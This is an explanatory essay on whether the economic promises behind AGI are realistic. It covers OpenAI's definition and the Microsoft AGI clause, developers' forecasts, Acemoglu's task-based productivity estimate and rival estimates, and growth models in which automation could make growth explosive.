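# Are the Economic Goals Behind AGI Realistic, and How Do They Weigh Against Its Risks?

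## What economic goals do AGI developers pursue, and what would make them hype?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, whereas older AI systems did one job, such as translating text or reading X-rays. Several companies say they are trying to build it, the best known being OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind. Together with the cloud companies and investors backing them, they spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips, data centres and power. Their leaders expect cures for diseases and much faster economic growth, and they tell investors to expect very large profits. Some critics think these predictions are salesmanship. Others take them seriously and fear that the same systems could do catastrophic harm, in the extreme case by killing everyone.

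These expectations concern different things, but people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another. The confusion begins with the term AGI, because OpenAI defined it in economic terms from the start.

### A goal defined by paid work

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and stated its mission as ensuring that such systems benefit all of humanity. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits the definition into two requirements, that the system be capable across many kinds of work and that it do that work without a person directing every action.

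This definition is attractive because it compares machines with humans at paid work, without having to settle whether a machine thinks or understands. But "most" could refer to tasks, hours or wages, and the choice affects the result. A system that did all office work but no nursing, cooking or bricklaying might meet the definition if measured by wages in a rich country, but fail if measured by hours worked worldwide. "Outperform" also doesn't account for cost, so a machine that drafted better contracts than a lawyer at fifty times the lawyer's fee would meet the standard and change very little. It also matters whether physical work counts. Fortune (2025) paraphrased OpenAI's definition as matching or exceeding humans at cognitive tasks only, which is a much easier standard to meet than the charter's wording.

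None of this would matter much outside seminar rooms if OpenAI had not put the word into a contract.

### The Microsoft clause

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and soon needed more money for computing power than donors would give. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that building a product would have meant changing its focus, so it would license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft instead. Microsoft could profit from those technologies, but its commercial rights would lapse once AGI arrived, reserving AGI for OpenAI's mission. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Fortune (2019) that it was crucial for AGI's economic benefits to be "widely distributed".

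Someone then has to decide when AGI has arrived. The 2019 contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in a lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft by Elon Musk, an early OpenAI donor. According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page contract defined AGI in almost exactly the charter's words, with all the gaps just described.

A later agreement, from 2023, tied AGI to a profit figure. OpenAI had by then capped what its investors could earn, and in December 2024 the news site The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given them. In the passage that Willison reproduces, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits to which the earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* adds a second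 requirement, that the systems outperform people at most commercially valuable work. Under the reported wording, OpenAI needed only the ability to generate the money, though popular retellings shortened this to "AGI is $100 billion in profit". Judging that ability requires a forecast, and two companies with opposite interests could argue over it for years. OpenAI was losing money at the time and expected no annual profit before 2029.

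The $100 billion was the sum at which the early investors would have received everything the caps allowed. GeekWire, a technology news site that covered the Musk trial, reported on a court document from January 2023, a memo in which Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected for the board a return of $92 billion on a cumulative investment of $13 billion. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) calls the figure a target. A footnote in the memo provided for the caps to rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would multiply them by about 2.07 in four years. If the AGI threshold rose with the caps, it would have doubled by 2029 without any change in the technology or in what anyone expected of it.

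Both companies came to find the arrangement awkward. OpenAI alone could declare AGI, and Microsoft worried that it might do so prematurely, according to Fortune. They rewrote the deal in October 2025. Under the terms Microsoft (2025) published, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI. Its exclusivity, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to confidential research methods still depended on the panel's verdict, though that access would end in 2030 at the latest. The companies named no panel members, criteria or definition of AGI, as The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out.

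The panel was short-lived. In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. On 27 April, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would keep paying it the same share of revenue until the end of 2030, up to an overall limit, and that these payments would be "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison took the quoted phrase to mean that the clause had ended, and GeekWire later reported that the companies had removed it.

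The episode shows the problem with defining a technical goal by money. Profit depends on prices, competitors, customers and contracts as well as on what a machine can do. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a net profit of about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, and nobody took this as proof that its software had reached human level. The error can also run the other way. If four companies all had general systems and undercut one another, perhaps none of them would ever earn $100 billion. Nor were OpenAI and Microsoft disinterested judges of whether a machine was intelligent, since an early declaration would have freed OpenAI from obligations and a late one would have kept Microsoft's income flowing. The lawyers who wrote in a dollar figure did have a real problem to solve, because no court could apply the charter's definition as it stands, but the figure was only slightly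 less vague and measured profit rather than ability.

Once AGI was no longer defined by money, the term could be used in other ways. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. A few days earlier, Altman had called it "a very poorly defined term" at best and said he had been about to call it an irrelevant marketing term, as reported in Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*.

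### What the developers say they want

If the word is this loose, the better evidence of what developers are after lies in the outcomes they describe.

Altman calls the goal abundance. In "Moore's Law for Everything" (2021), he predicted that AI would push the price of many kinds of labour towards zero and move so much wealth from workers to owners that governments should tax large companies and land and pay the proceeds to every adult. He came closer to an argument in "Three Observations" (February 2025), where he wrote that a model's intelligence grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent on it, so each equal step up costs several times more than the last. He also held that the social and economic value of each step grows faster than exponentially. Because he expected value to grow faster than cost, he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to end soon. This conclusion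 depends on the claim about value, for which the essay gives no measurement. Even if that claim is right, value to society is not the same as revenue to OpenAI.

Altman (2026) mixes the two again in *Our principles*, a public statement published the day before the Microsoft clause ended. He names "universal prosperity" as a goal and adds that governments may need new economic models if everyone is to share in it. He then gives his belief in this prosperity as the reason OpenAI buys huge amounts of computing power while its revenue is relatively small, though an investor would want a different reason.

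Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts science first. His essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024) avoids the term AGI, which he thought had gathered too much science fiction and hype, and speaks of "powerful AI", on the picture of a country of geniuses in a data centre. He guessed that such systems could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years. On economics he was less sure. He named growth of 20% a year in developing countries as a dream scenario, and he spent some pages on what would hold even geniuses back: experiments take time, clinical trials need patients, and governments can be corrupt or slow. The medical prediction has since found a second audience. On 19 November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange, Amodei said that sufficiently powerful AI working with people "could compress a century of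 scientific and medical progress into a decade", as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Hits Major Milestone with Nasdaq Market Debut* reports. The claim had hardly changed in two years, but some of the people listening now owned the stock. (He also promised to take as long over training and deployment as safety required, which is not what most chief executives tell shareholders on their first day.)

The three researchers who founded the start-up Mechanize in 2025 are blunter about their goal, which is to automate all paid work. Their launch announcement, which also served to attract backers and recruits, put the size of the market at the world's total wages, about $60 trillion a year. That figure is hard to reconcile with Altman's 2021 essay. If AI drives the price of labour towards zero, AI sellers will collect only a small fraction of today's wage bill, unless people buy vastly more work once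 it is cheap. The wage bill measures what customers might save, so it is a poor guide to what a seller might earn.

The largest figures come from Masayoshi Son, who runs SoftBank, a Japanese investment group and major backer of OpenAI. At an investment conference in Riyadh in October 2024, he forecast that "artificial super intelligence", which he defines as 10,000 times smarter than a human, would arrive by 2035. He said it would need about $9 trillion in cumulative investment and called that reasonable. In Tokyo in December 2025, he estimated that such AI would produce at least a tenth of world output within ten years, more than repaying trillions of dollars in spending, and asked where the bubble was. A tenth of today's world output is roughly $11 trillion a year, but that figure is sales before the costs of electricity, chips and staff, and the tenth is an assumption.

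Son, speaking to investors, made more extravagant claims than Altman and Amodei did in their essays for the general public. The most sober projection is the $92 billion in Microsoft's memo, which was written for the company's own board and seen by outsiders only because of a lawsuit. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, confirmed the figures in court and, as GeekWire reported, said that the return could just as easily have been zero. *Our principles* contains no similar statement about investors' money.

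### Four claims, and the numbers that bear on them

These statements involve four separate claims. The capability claim is that AI systems will be able to do most paid work. The growth claim is that such systems would greatly raise total output. The profit claim is that the developers of these systems will earn back their investment. The welfare claim is that people will be better off overall, after counting the harms and risks. Son's estimate depends on the first three. Amodei's prediction of a century of medical progress in a decade depends on a version of the capability claim and is mostly about welfare, so it could come true even if Anthropic's shareholders lost their entire investment.

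Economists measure total output as gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. GDP can rise simply because people work more or firms install more machines, so to isolate technical progress economists use total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. In the usual textbook form,

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α),

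where Y is output, K capital, L labour, α the weight of capital, and A total factor productivity. Suppose α is one third, and in some year output grows by 3%, capital by 4% and labour by 1%. Capital accounts for about 1.3 points of the growth and labour for about 0.7, which leaves 1% for A. The distinction is worth some care in the case of AI, because building a data centre adds to GDP while the builders are at work, whether or not the finished building ever does anything useful.

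The profit claim depends on how revenue compares with capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets (here mostly chips, data centres and power). AI companies often quote revenue as a run rate, meaning a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year. A firm that took in $3 billion a month for eleven months and $5 billion in the twelfth has a run rate of $60 billion but annual revenue of $38 billion, both before subtracting costs.

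### Good railways, bad shares

An industry can grow while its investors lose money, as happened with British railways in the 1840s. In 1843 Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway. Steam trains worked, the early lines were profitable, and investors rushed to finance more. In 1846 alone, Parliament authorised over 4,000 miles of new track. Railway share prices roughly doubled between 1843 and the summer of 1845. The economic historians Gareth Campbell and John Turner estimate that by 1850 prices had fallen about two thirds from their peak. Many buyers had paid only a deposit on their shares and owed the rest in instalments, which the companies kept demanding as prices fell.

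Yet the railways were a success. Britain had some 6,000 miles of line by 1850, and passengers, farmers and manufacturers used it heavily. Shareholders had misjudged who would benefit. Construction cost more than promoters had forecast, and rival lines split the traffic between the same towns, so much of the gain went to passengers and coal shippers. Anyone who predicted in 1845 that railways would transform the country was right, but investing on that prediction would have been ruinous.

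The railway case shows that an important technology can still be a bad investment, so a crash in AI shares would not prove the technology worthless. The case doesn't establish how likely AI investors are to suffer similar losses, and people who bought railway shares early, or after the crash, could do well.

### Hype, overblown, appropriate

A claim is appropriate if its size, date and degree of confidence fit the evidence. It is overblown if the effect is real but smaller, later or less certain than the speaker makes out. What would count differs from claim to claim:

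| Claim | Appropriate if | Overblown if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI does most paid jobs reliably, without close supervision, by about the stated date | AI does many tasks well, but people must still check and direct it, or the date slips by many years |
| Growth | GDP and total factor productivity rise by roughly the promised amount | they rise measurably, by a fraction of it |
| Profit | revenue covers running costs, replacement of worn-out hardware and a return on the capital | revenue is large, but investors do not get their money back |
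| Welfare | the gains outweigh the harms and the risk of catastrophe, for people generally | people gain, but by much less than claimed after one subtracts the harms and the risk |

Hype is a claim that goes beyond the evidence and is meant to attract money or attention. A claim must meet both conditions to count as hype. Anthropic's interest in its own share price does not make Amodei's forecast about medicine false, or even unsupported, and a professor with nothing to sell can be badly wrong without hyping anything. The test depends on the evidence available when the person speaks, so readers can apply it now rather than wait until 2035, and a claim can be hype even if it later comes true.

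Brockman spoke of the "AGI era" at a product launch, so his statement meets the first half of the definition. Business Standard reports that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials, and that Astra scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating workflows with several steps. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, using a setup that let it keep its own reasoning between moves. On the standard test, which is the same for every company's models, it scored 62.7%. These are remarkable results for any machine, but benchmark scores are not shares of the economy, and a system that fails more than half of a set of office workflows has not yet been shown to outperform people at most economically valuable work. By the charter's definition of AGI, Brockman's statement therefore went further than the evidence OpenAI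 published with it. If AGI is instead a "spiritual concept", the statement cannot be wrong, so it gives an investor or a government nothing to act on.

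## How do economists arrive at modest forecasts of AI's effect?

Economists who forecast AI's effect on growth usually start with the tasks people do now rather than with AGI. They estimate what share of those tasks AI could make cheaper, then multiply that share by the saving. Most forecast that AI will add between almost nothing and about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, far less than the developers predict. Anyone can redo the calculation, so it is fairly easy to find which assumptions the forecasters disagree on.

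The multiplication rests on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose invoicing accounts for 2% of all costs in an economy, and new software makes it 30% cheaper. The economy can then produce the same output with 0.6% fewer resources (2% × 30%), so total factor productivity rises by about 0.6%. Economists don't have to trace how invoices affect every other industry, because in a competitive market the amount people spend on a task already reflects how much an improvement in it is worth. The result is exact only for small changes. If invoicing became almost free, people might do far more of it, or they might spend the savings on things that software can't make cheaper, and 2% would no longer be the right weight.

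### Acemoglu's four inputs

The best-known forecast of this kind comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which he first circulated in 2024, used a version of Hulten's theorem with four inputs:

gain in total factor productivity = share of the economy exposed to AI × fraction of that share worth automating × saving in labour cost × labour's share of total cost

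He explained his choices to Nathan and Grimberg (2024) for *Gen AI*, a Goldman Sachs report. He took his exposure figure, about 20% of tasks weighted by their economic value, from a study in which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues rated how much of each job task AI could do. He took the fraction of those tasks worth automating, 23%, from a study of computer vision (software that interprets images). Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of all tasks.

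His figure for labour savings, 27%, is the average of two experiments, one in which customer service agents with an AI assistant completed 14% more work and one in which professionals using ChatGPT wrote 40% faster. He left out a third experiment, which found a 56% gain among programmers, because the programming task was unusually simple. Labour is only part of the cost of a task, so a 27% saving on labour lowers the total cost by about 14%. The calculation is then

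0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066,

or 0.66% over ten years, which is less than 0.07 percentage points a year. (The labour share of 0.535 is the value that reproduces his total. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quotes 0.71% from the first draft, where the share was 0.57.) Acemoglu then lowered the estimate to 0.53%, because he expects AI to save less on hard tasks, where success depends on context and there is often no clear right answer to learn from. He puts the gain in GDP at roughly 0.9% over the decade.

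These inputs rest on thin evidence. One comes from image recognition rather than language models, and another averages two experiments with early tools. Better evidence could raise or lower the total, so the thin evidence alone doesn't mean the total is too low.

### What a 10% gain would require

Masayoshi Son forecasts that AI will produce a tenth of world output within ten years. If all of that output were additional, this would require a gain of roughly 10%. Acemoglu's first two inputs imply that AI will do 4.6% of the economy's tasks, so the formula would give a gain of at most 4.6%, even if AI did those tasks at no cost.

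A 10% gain therefore requires much wider use. With labour at 57% of costs, AI would produce that gain if it were usable in 60% of the economy, worth using in 70% of those cases, and able to cut labour costs by 42% wherever firms used it. If firms used AI in only 20% of the economy, it would have to eliminate about 88% of the labour there. Both combinations are possible, but each requires much more than AI making many office workers somewhat faster.

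*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) arrives at 20% over ten years. The paper tests language models on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, projects further improvement, and puts an average productivity boost of 175% per task into Acemoglu's formula. With his other inputs unchanged, even that boost would give less than 5%, so some of them must have risen too. The paper also treats "labor cost savings" and "productivity boost" as the same parameter, which makes little difference at 14% but a great deal at 175%. Someone who produces 175% more per hour needs 64% less time for each piece of work, and a cost saving can never exceed 100%.

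### Why other estimates are larger

*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), written for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, differs from Acemoglu's estimate mainly in the share of GDP it treats as exposed to AI. Eloundou and colleagues had sorted tasks into five bands by how much of the task AI could do, and scored the bands from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The middle band, where AI could do 50–90% of the task, scored 0.5. Acemoglu took that score to mean that AI could do half of the task, and he excluded the band. Arnon went back to the percentages, counted the middle band at 70%, and found that 40% of GDP was exposed, twice Acemoglu's figure. Arnon's reading fits the original definitions better, so Acemoglu's exposure figure looks too low by about half.

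Arnon still projects only a small gain, of 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. He kept the 23% for profitable automation, let labour savings rise from 25% to 40% over the coming decades, and assumed that firms would adopt AI about as gradually as they adopted personal computers and cloud computing. The yearly contribution peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then fades, because firms will already have automated most of the tasks that are profitable to automate.

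Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used Acemoglu's formula with larger values for three of the inputs:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 ≈ 0.068,

or 6.8% over ten years, ten times Acemoglu's result. The 60% for exposure makes the largest difference. It comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require, rather than of individual tasks, and it measures the share of work exposed, not the share of GDP. Aghion and Bunel assume the two are similar. For profitability they argue that computing costs are falling by 22% a year, which would raise the fraction worth automating from 23% to about 50% within a decade. They also include the programming experiment that Acemoglu left out. When they combine the lowest and then the highest values they consider reasonable, the estimate runs from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year.

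They also tried a method that compares AI with earlier technologies instead of analyzing tasks. Productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points a year during Europe's electricity boom in the 1920s and by 0.8 points during the American computer boom around 2000, so AI might have a similar effect. This is a useful check against what major technologies have done before, but it assumes that AI is comparable to electricity or computers, which is disputed.

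In March 2023 Goldman Sachs published a much larger estimate in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*. Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues judged that AI could do a quarter of current work in the United States, close to Acemoglu's 20%. Unlike him, they did not limit the gain to tasks that would be profitable to automate at today's costs, and they counted the output of displaced workers who find other jobs, including jobs that AI creates. They estimated that AI would raise annual growth in US labour productivity (output per hour worked) by just under 1.5 percentage points for ten years, and would eventually make world GDP 7% higher.

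Goldman Sachs' ten-year period was to begin after "widespread adoption", for which the bank gave no date. Its summary for the public, *Generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent*, put the larger-sounding number in the title. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* gave a much lower, dated forecast, in which AI would add 0.4 percentage points to annual US growth by 2034. Much of the difference between Goldman Sachs and the sceptics therefore depends on when firms adopt the technology.

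For *Estimating productivity gains*, published in November 2025, Anthropic, which sells AI, had Claude read 100,000 of its own conversations with users and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without help. The average was about 90 minutes, and Claude estimated that people had saved 80% of that time. Anthropic assumed that everyone would adopt current models over ten years, that the models would not improve, and that tasks missing from the sample would gain nothing. On these assumptions, it calculated that AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or about 1.1 points to total factor productivity growth.

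That is about 16 times Acemoglu's figure, mostly because the saving per task is larger. A worker who needs 80% less time is five times as fast, and Anthropic measured this gain as the natural logarithm of five, about 1.61. At that rate, the affected tasks need to make up only about 11% of paid work to reach 18% over ten years. The share of work affected is therefore a little over twice Acemoglu's 4.6%, while the gain per task is about six times his 27%. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post comparing the two, also attributes the gap to the gain per task.

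The logarithm is the right measure if people buy enough additional work from the faster workers to keep total spending on those tasks constant. If people wanted only the same amount of work as before, saving 80% of the time on 11% of the work would free about 9% of all hours, and the yearly gain would fall to roughly 0.9 points.

The 80% average time saving is also doubtful. Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 real software tasks, where they correlated with the recorded times almost as well as the developers' own estimates (0.44 against 0.50). This correlation shows that Claude's estimates tend to be higher for longer tasks, but not that the average saving is correct. Claude also has no data on the time people spend checking and repairing its work after the conversation ends. Anthropic acknowledges this and notes that randomised trials have found savings of 56%, 40%, 26%, 14%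 and even less than zero. It calls its result an exercise rather than a prediction.

Researchers connected with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimate AI's effect industry by industry. *Miracle or Myth?* also accounts for likely adoption rates and trade between industries, and puts the gain in total factor productivity at 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) applied the same approach to data on 65 industries in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* and found a gain of up to 0.9 points for the United States. SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* estimates labour productivity gains of 0.4 to 1.3 points a year in countries such as the United States and Britain, which have large finance and technology sectors, and 0.2 to 0.8 points in countries such as Italy and Japan.

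The table divides ten-year totals by ten so that all the estimates are annual. The rows are still not perfectly comparable, because some measure labour productivity and others measure total factor productivity. Labour productivity usually rises by more, because firms respond to better technology by investing in more equipment.

| Estimate | Percentage points a year | What it measures | Input that differs most from Acemoglu's |
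|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | total factor productivity, US | – |
| Arnon | 0.15 on average to 2035 | total factor productivity, US | exposure: 40% of GDP |
| *Miracle or Myth?* | 0.25–0.6 | total factor productivity | adoption rates, by industry |
| Goldman Sachs, dated forecast | 0.4 by 2034 | GDP, US | no profitability limit, but gradual adoption |
| Aghion and Bunel, task formula | 0.68 (range 0.07–1.24) | total factor productivity | exposure: 60% of work |
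| Hatzius and colleagues, world | 0.7, if spread over ten years | GDP | no profitability limit; displaced workers find new jobs |
| Filippucci and colleagues | up to 0.9 | total factor productivity, US | separate gains for 65 industries |
| Aghion and Bunel, history | 0.8–1.3 | labour productivity | none: compares past technologies |
| Hatzius and colleagues, US | just under 1.5 after wide adoption | labour productivity | no profitability limit; displaced workers find new jobs |
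| Anthropic | 1.8 (1.1 for total factor productivity) | labour productivity, US | time saved per task: 80% |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | 2.0 | productivity | boost per task: 175% |

### New products and faster science

Critics of the task method object mainly to what it omits. An economist applying it to the internet in 1994 could have counted cheaper letters and catalogues, but not search engines or online maps, because nobody was yet paid to make them. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the list in Acemoglu's own paper of four ways AI could raise productivity. His estimate counts the gains from two of them, automating existing tasks and helping the workers who do them, but not the gains from improving work that machines already do or from creating new tasks and products.

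The forecasts' larger omission is AI's effect on science. When AI makes existing work cheaper, growth speeds up while firms adopt it, then returns to its old rate at a higher level of output. Aghion and Bunel argue that growth could be permanently faster if AI also helped researchers find new ideas. They compare AI with the improvements in glass polishing that led to microscopes and so to the discovery of germs. An economist who valued better polishing by its share of glassmakers' costs would have missed almost all of its benefit. Aghion and Bunel don't estimate how much AI could raise growth this way, and they note that someone still has to test the millions of new materials an AI system might suggest.

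Acemoglu accepts much of this. He told Nathan and Grimberg that he disagreed with more optimistic forecasters more about timing than about the technology's ultimate promise. He thinks AI could change scientific discovery over 20 or 30 years, with people still directing the work, but expects few if any such changes within ten. He also said that new tasks and products are "not a law of nature". *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a table of economists' predictions, records his concern about AI tasks with "negative social value", which could add to GDP while leaving people worse off.

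The reply is reasonable for a ten-year forecast made in 2024, because drug trials and factory construction alone could take up most of the decade. It is also his own judgement, since the formula doesn't determine how soon new products will arrive. Anyone who expects AI to speed up research within a few years can accept his arithmetic and still reject his forecast.

### Which inputs are out of date

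Of Acemoglu's inputs, the estimate that firms could profitably automate 23% of exposed tasks within ten years has held up least well. Aghion and Bunel point out that the underlying study calculated this figure at then-current costs and only for computer vision. Using it for a whole decade therefore assumes that AI will not become cheaper relative to human labor in that time.

The exposure estimate is probably too low as well, partly because of the misread scale and partly because the ratings date from 2023, when chatbots mostly answered one question at a time. But Acemoglu's broader point is still persuasive. He expected AI to do little for physical work in transport, manufacturing and mining, and its success at office tasks is no evidence against that.

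It is harder to say whether Acemoglu's 27% labour saving is out of date, because the saving depends on reliability as well as speed. Suppose GPT-6 Astra's 41.4% score on multi-step workflows is its success rate, a workflow takes a person an hour, checking the AI's attempt takes 10 minutes, and a failed attempt is useless. The person then spends an average of 10 minutes checking and 35 minutes redoing failures, which saves about a quarter of the hour, close to his figure. If the success rate rose to 90%, the saving would be nearly three quarters. Greater reliability could therefore raise the labour saving quickly, even if the system became no faster.

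Correcting only the inputs that are clearly too low gives a moderate result. With Arnon's 40% for exposure, Aghion and Bunel's 50% for profitability, and labour savings of 25% to 40%, the formula gives a gain of about 3% to 4.5% over ten years, or 0.3 to 0.45 percentage points a year. That is four to seven times Acemoglu's estimate but less than half of a 10% gain.

Official forecasters have been slower to revise their forecasts. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which makes budget projections for the US Congress, expected AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the next decade, according to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?* Other estimates are higher. Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London extrapolates from investment in software, data and research rather than from lists of tasks. His central estimate is that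 AI will add as much as 1 point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States but only about 0.3 points in Europe, according to the abstract in MS2Discovery's *Distinguished visiting speaker AI as an innovation*. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) describes a scenario that a team at Yale built from a survey of economists, technologists and others, in which US productivity grows by 2.5% a year over the next five years, compared with 1.8% over the past decade.

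An extra 0.7 points would be a large change by historical standards, though far below the 20% growth that Amodei called a dream scenario for developing countries. But most of these forecasts concern AI that helps with part of the work, so they are weak evidence about what would follow if the capability claim came true. Goldman Sachs' *What is the US economy's potential growth rate?*, for example, forecasts productivity growth of about 1.7% a year through 2029 and 1.9% in the early 2030s, and treats AGI as a risk to that forecast that could bring a much larger acceleration. Hulten's theorem cannot be used to estimate the size of that acceleration, because it applies only to small changes, which would not include a system that could do most paid work.

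## Could automating most work make growth explosive?

Economists use growth models to study an economy in which AI does most paid work. These models track output, investment and research from year to year instead of adding up savings on today's tasks. Some produce faster growth than any country has ever had, while others produce almost no change for decades. Sometimes the same model can produce either result, depending on a few numbers that nobody has measured well.

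### When output can buy workers

Tom Davidson made the case for very fast growth in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He calls growth explosive if world output rises by more than 30% a year, and asks whether this could happen by 2100. Since 1900 the world economy has grown by about 3% a year, doubling every 20 to 30 years. At 30% it would double every two or three years.

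Growth sped up greatly over the past 10,000 years, and Davidson starts from that record rather than from the past century, which makes explosive growth sound absurd. He explains the acceleration by a loop in which more food supported more people, more people had more ideas, and better tools produced more food, so labour, capital and technology all increased when output did. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. Extra output then bought more machines but no longer produced more workers, and growth in the richest countries has been steady for about 150 years. AI that could replace workers would close the loop again, because firms could spend their profits on more computers to do the work.

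Some arithmetic shows how far this goes by itself. If machines did all the work, output would be proportional to the stock of machines, and

growth = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) assumes that people invest 20% of output, that each dollar of capital produces 40 cents of output a year, and that 5% of capital wears out each year. If machines no more productive than today's capital replaced every worker, growth would be 0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05, or 3% a year, which is about what it is now. Growth of 30% would require each dollar of machinery to produce 4.4 times as much, or people to invest far more. But if the machines improved by 10% a year, growth would start at 13% and pass 30% after about 12 years.

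Machines might improve faster still if they did the research. Economists commonly assume that

new ideas per year = constant × (research effort)^λ × (existing ideas)^φ.

Jones and Tonetti set λ to 1 and φ to −2 because earlier studies found that industries needed more and more researchers to sustain the same rate of progress. With these values, research effort has to grow three times as fast as the stock of ideas for progress to stay steady. The number of human researchers can't grow that fast for long. If machines did the research, effort could grow as fast as people could build them, which might more than offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

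Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu weigh the case for and against explosive growth in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They name three sources of acceleration: an AI workforce that restores the old loop, the speed at which that workforce could expand, and the jump in output while automation is under way. They then consider nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation, and judge that most would probably not be decisive. They find explosive growth plausible if AI can replace labour broadly, but don't think anyone should be highly confident of it.

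Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, built a simulation of this loop called *GATE* (2025). In the model, investment buys computing power, computing power and better algorithms let AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment and research. Expanding quickly costs more than expanding slowly, which keeps the simulated economy from automating everything at once. Users can change the assumptions, so GATE is more useful for finding out which ones matter than for forecasting.

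### Baumol's quartet

All of these models depend on machines that can do nearly everything. If people still have to do some essential work, that work can hold back the rest.

The economist William Baumol described the problem, now called Baumol's cost disease, in the 1960s. A string quartet takes four players as long to perform today as when it was written. Factories, meanwhile, came to produce far more per worker and paid higher wages, so orchestras had to raise pay too or lose their musicians. Concerts therefore became expensive compared with cars and clothes. Goods that become easier to make also become cheaper, so people spend a shrinking share of their income on them, and work whose productivity grows slowly makes up more and more of the economy.

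Computers have followed this pattern. According to Jones and Tonetti, a chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that goes to computers and related equipment rose from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%.

How much the slow work matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another. Above 1, an economy can manage without a given task if it has enough of the others, while below 1, every task is essential. At an elasticity of 0.5, output behaves like average speed on a journey of fixed length. If a driver covers half the distance instantly, the other half takes as long as before, so her average speed only doubles. If she covers 90% instantly, it rises tenfold. Likewise, unlimited productivity in half of all tasks would double output,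 and in 90% of tasks would multiply it by ten, as long as everyone else stayed in the same job.

Displaced workers would have little reason to stay in place. Suppose people start out spread evenly over all the tasks. Once machines take over half of them, the displaced workers can join the others, and each remaining task gets twice as many people. Output then quadruples instead of doubling. With 90% of tasks automated, each remaining task gets ten times as many people, and output rises a hundredfold. If s is the share of tasks automated and σ the elasticity, output is multiplied by (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)) when inputs stay in place and by (1/(1−s))^(1/(1−σ)) when workers move. The table also gives results for 0.3, the elasticity Jones and Tonetti prefer.

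| Share of tasks with unlimited productivity | σ = 0.5, inputs stay | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.3, inputs stay | σ = 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | ×2 | ×4 | ×1.3 | ×2.7 |
| 90% | ×10 | ×100 | ×2.7 | ×27 |
| 99% | ×100 | ×10,000 | ×7.2 | ×720 |

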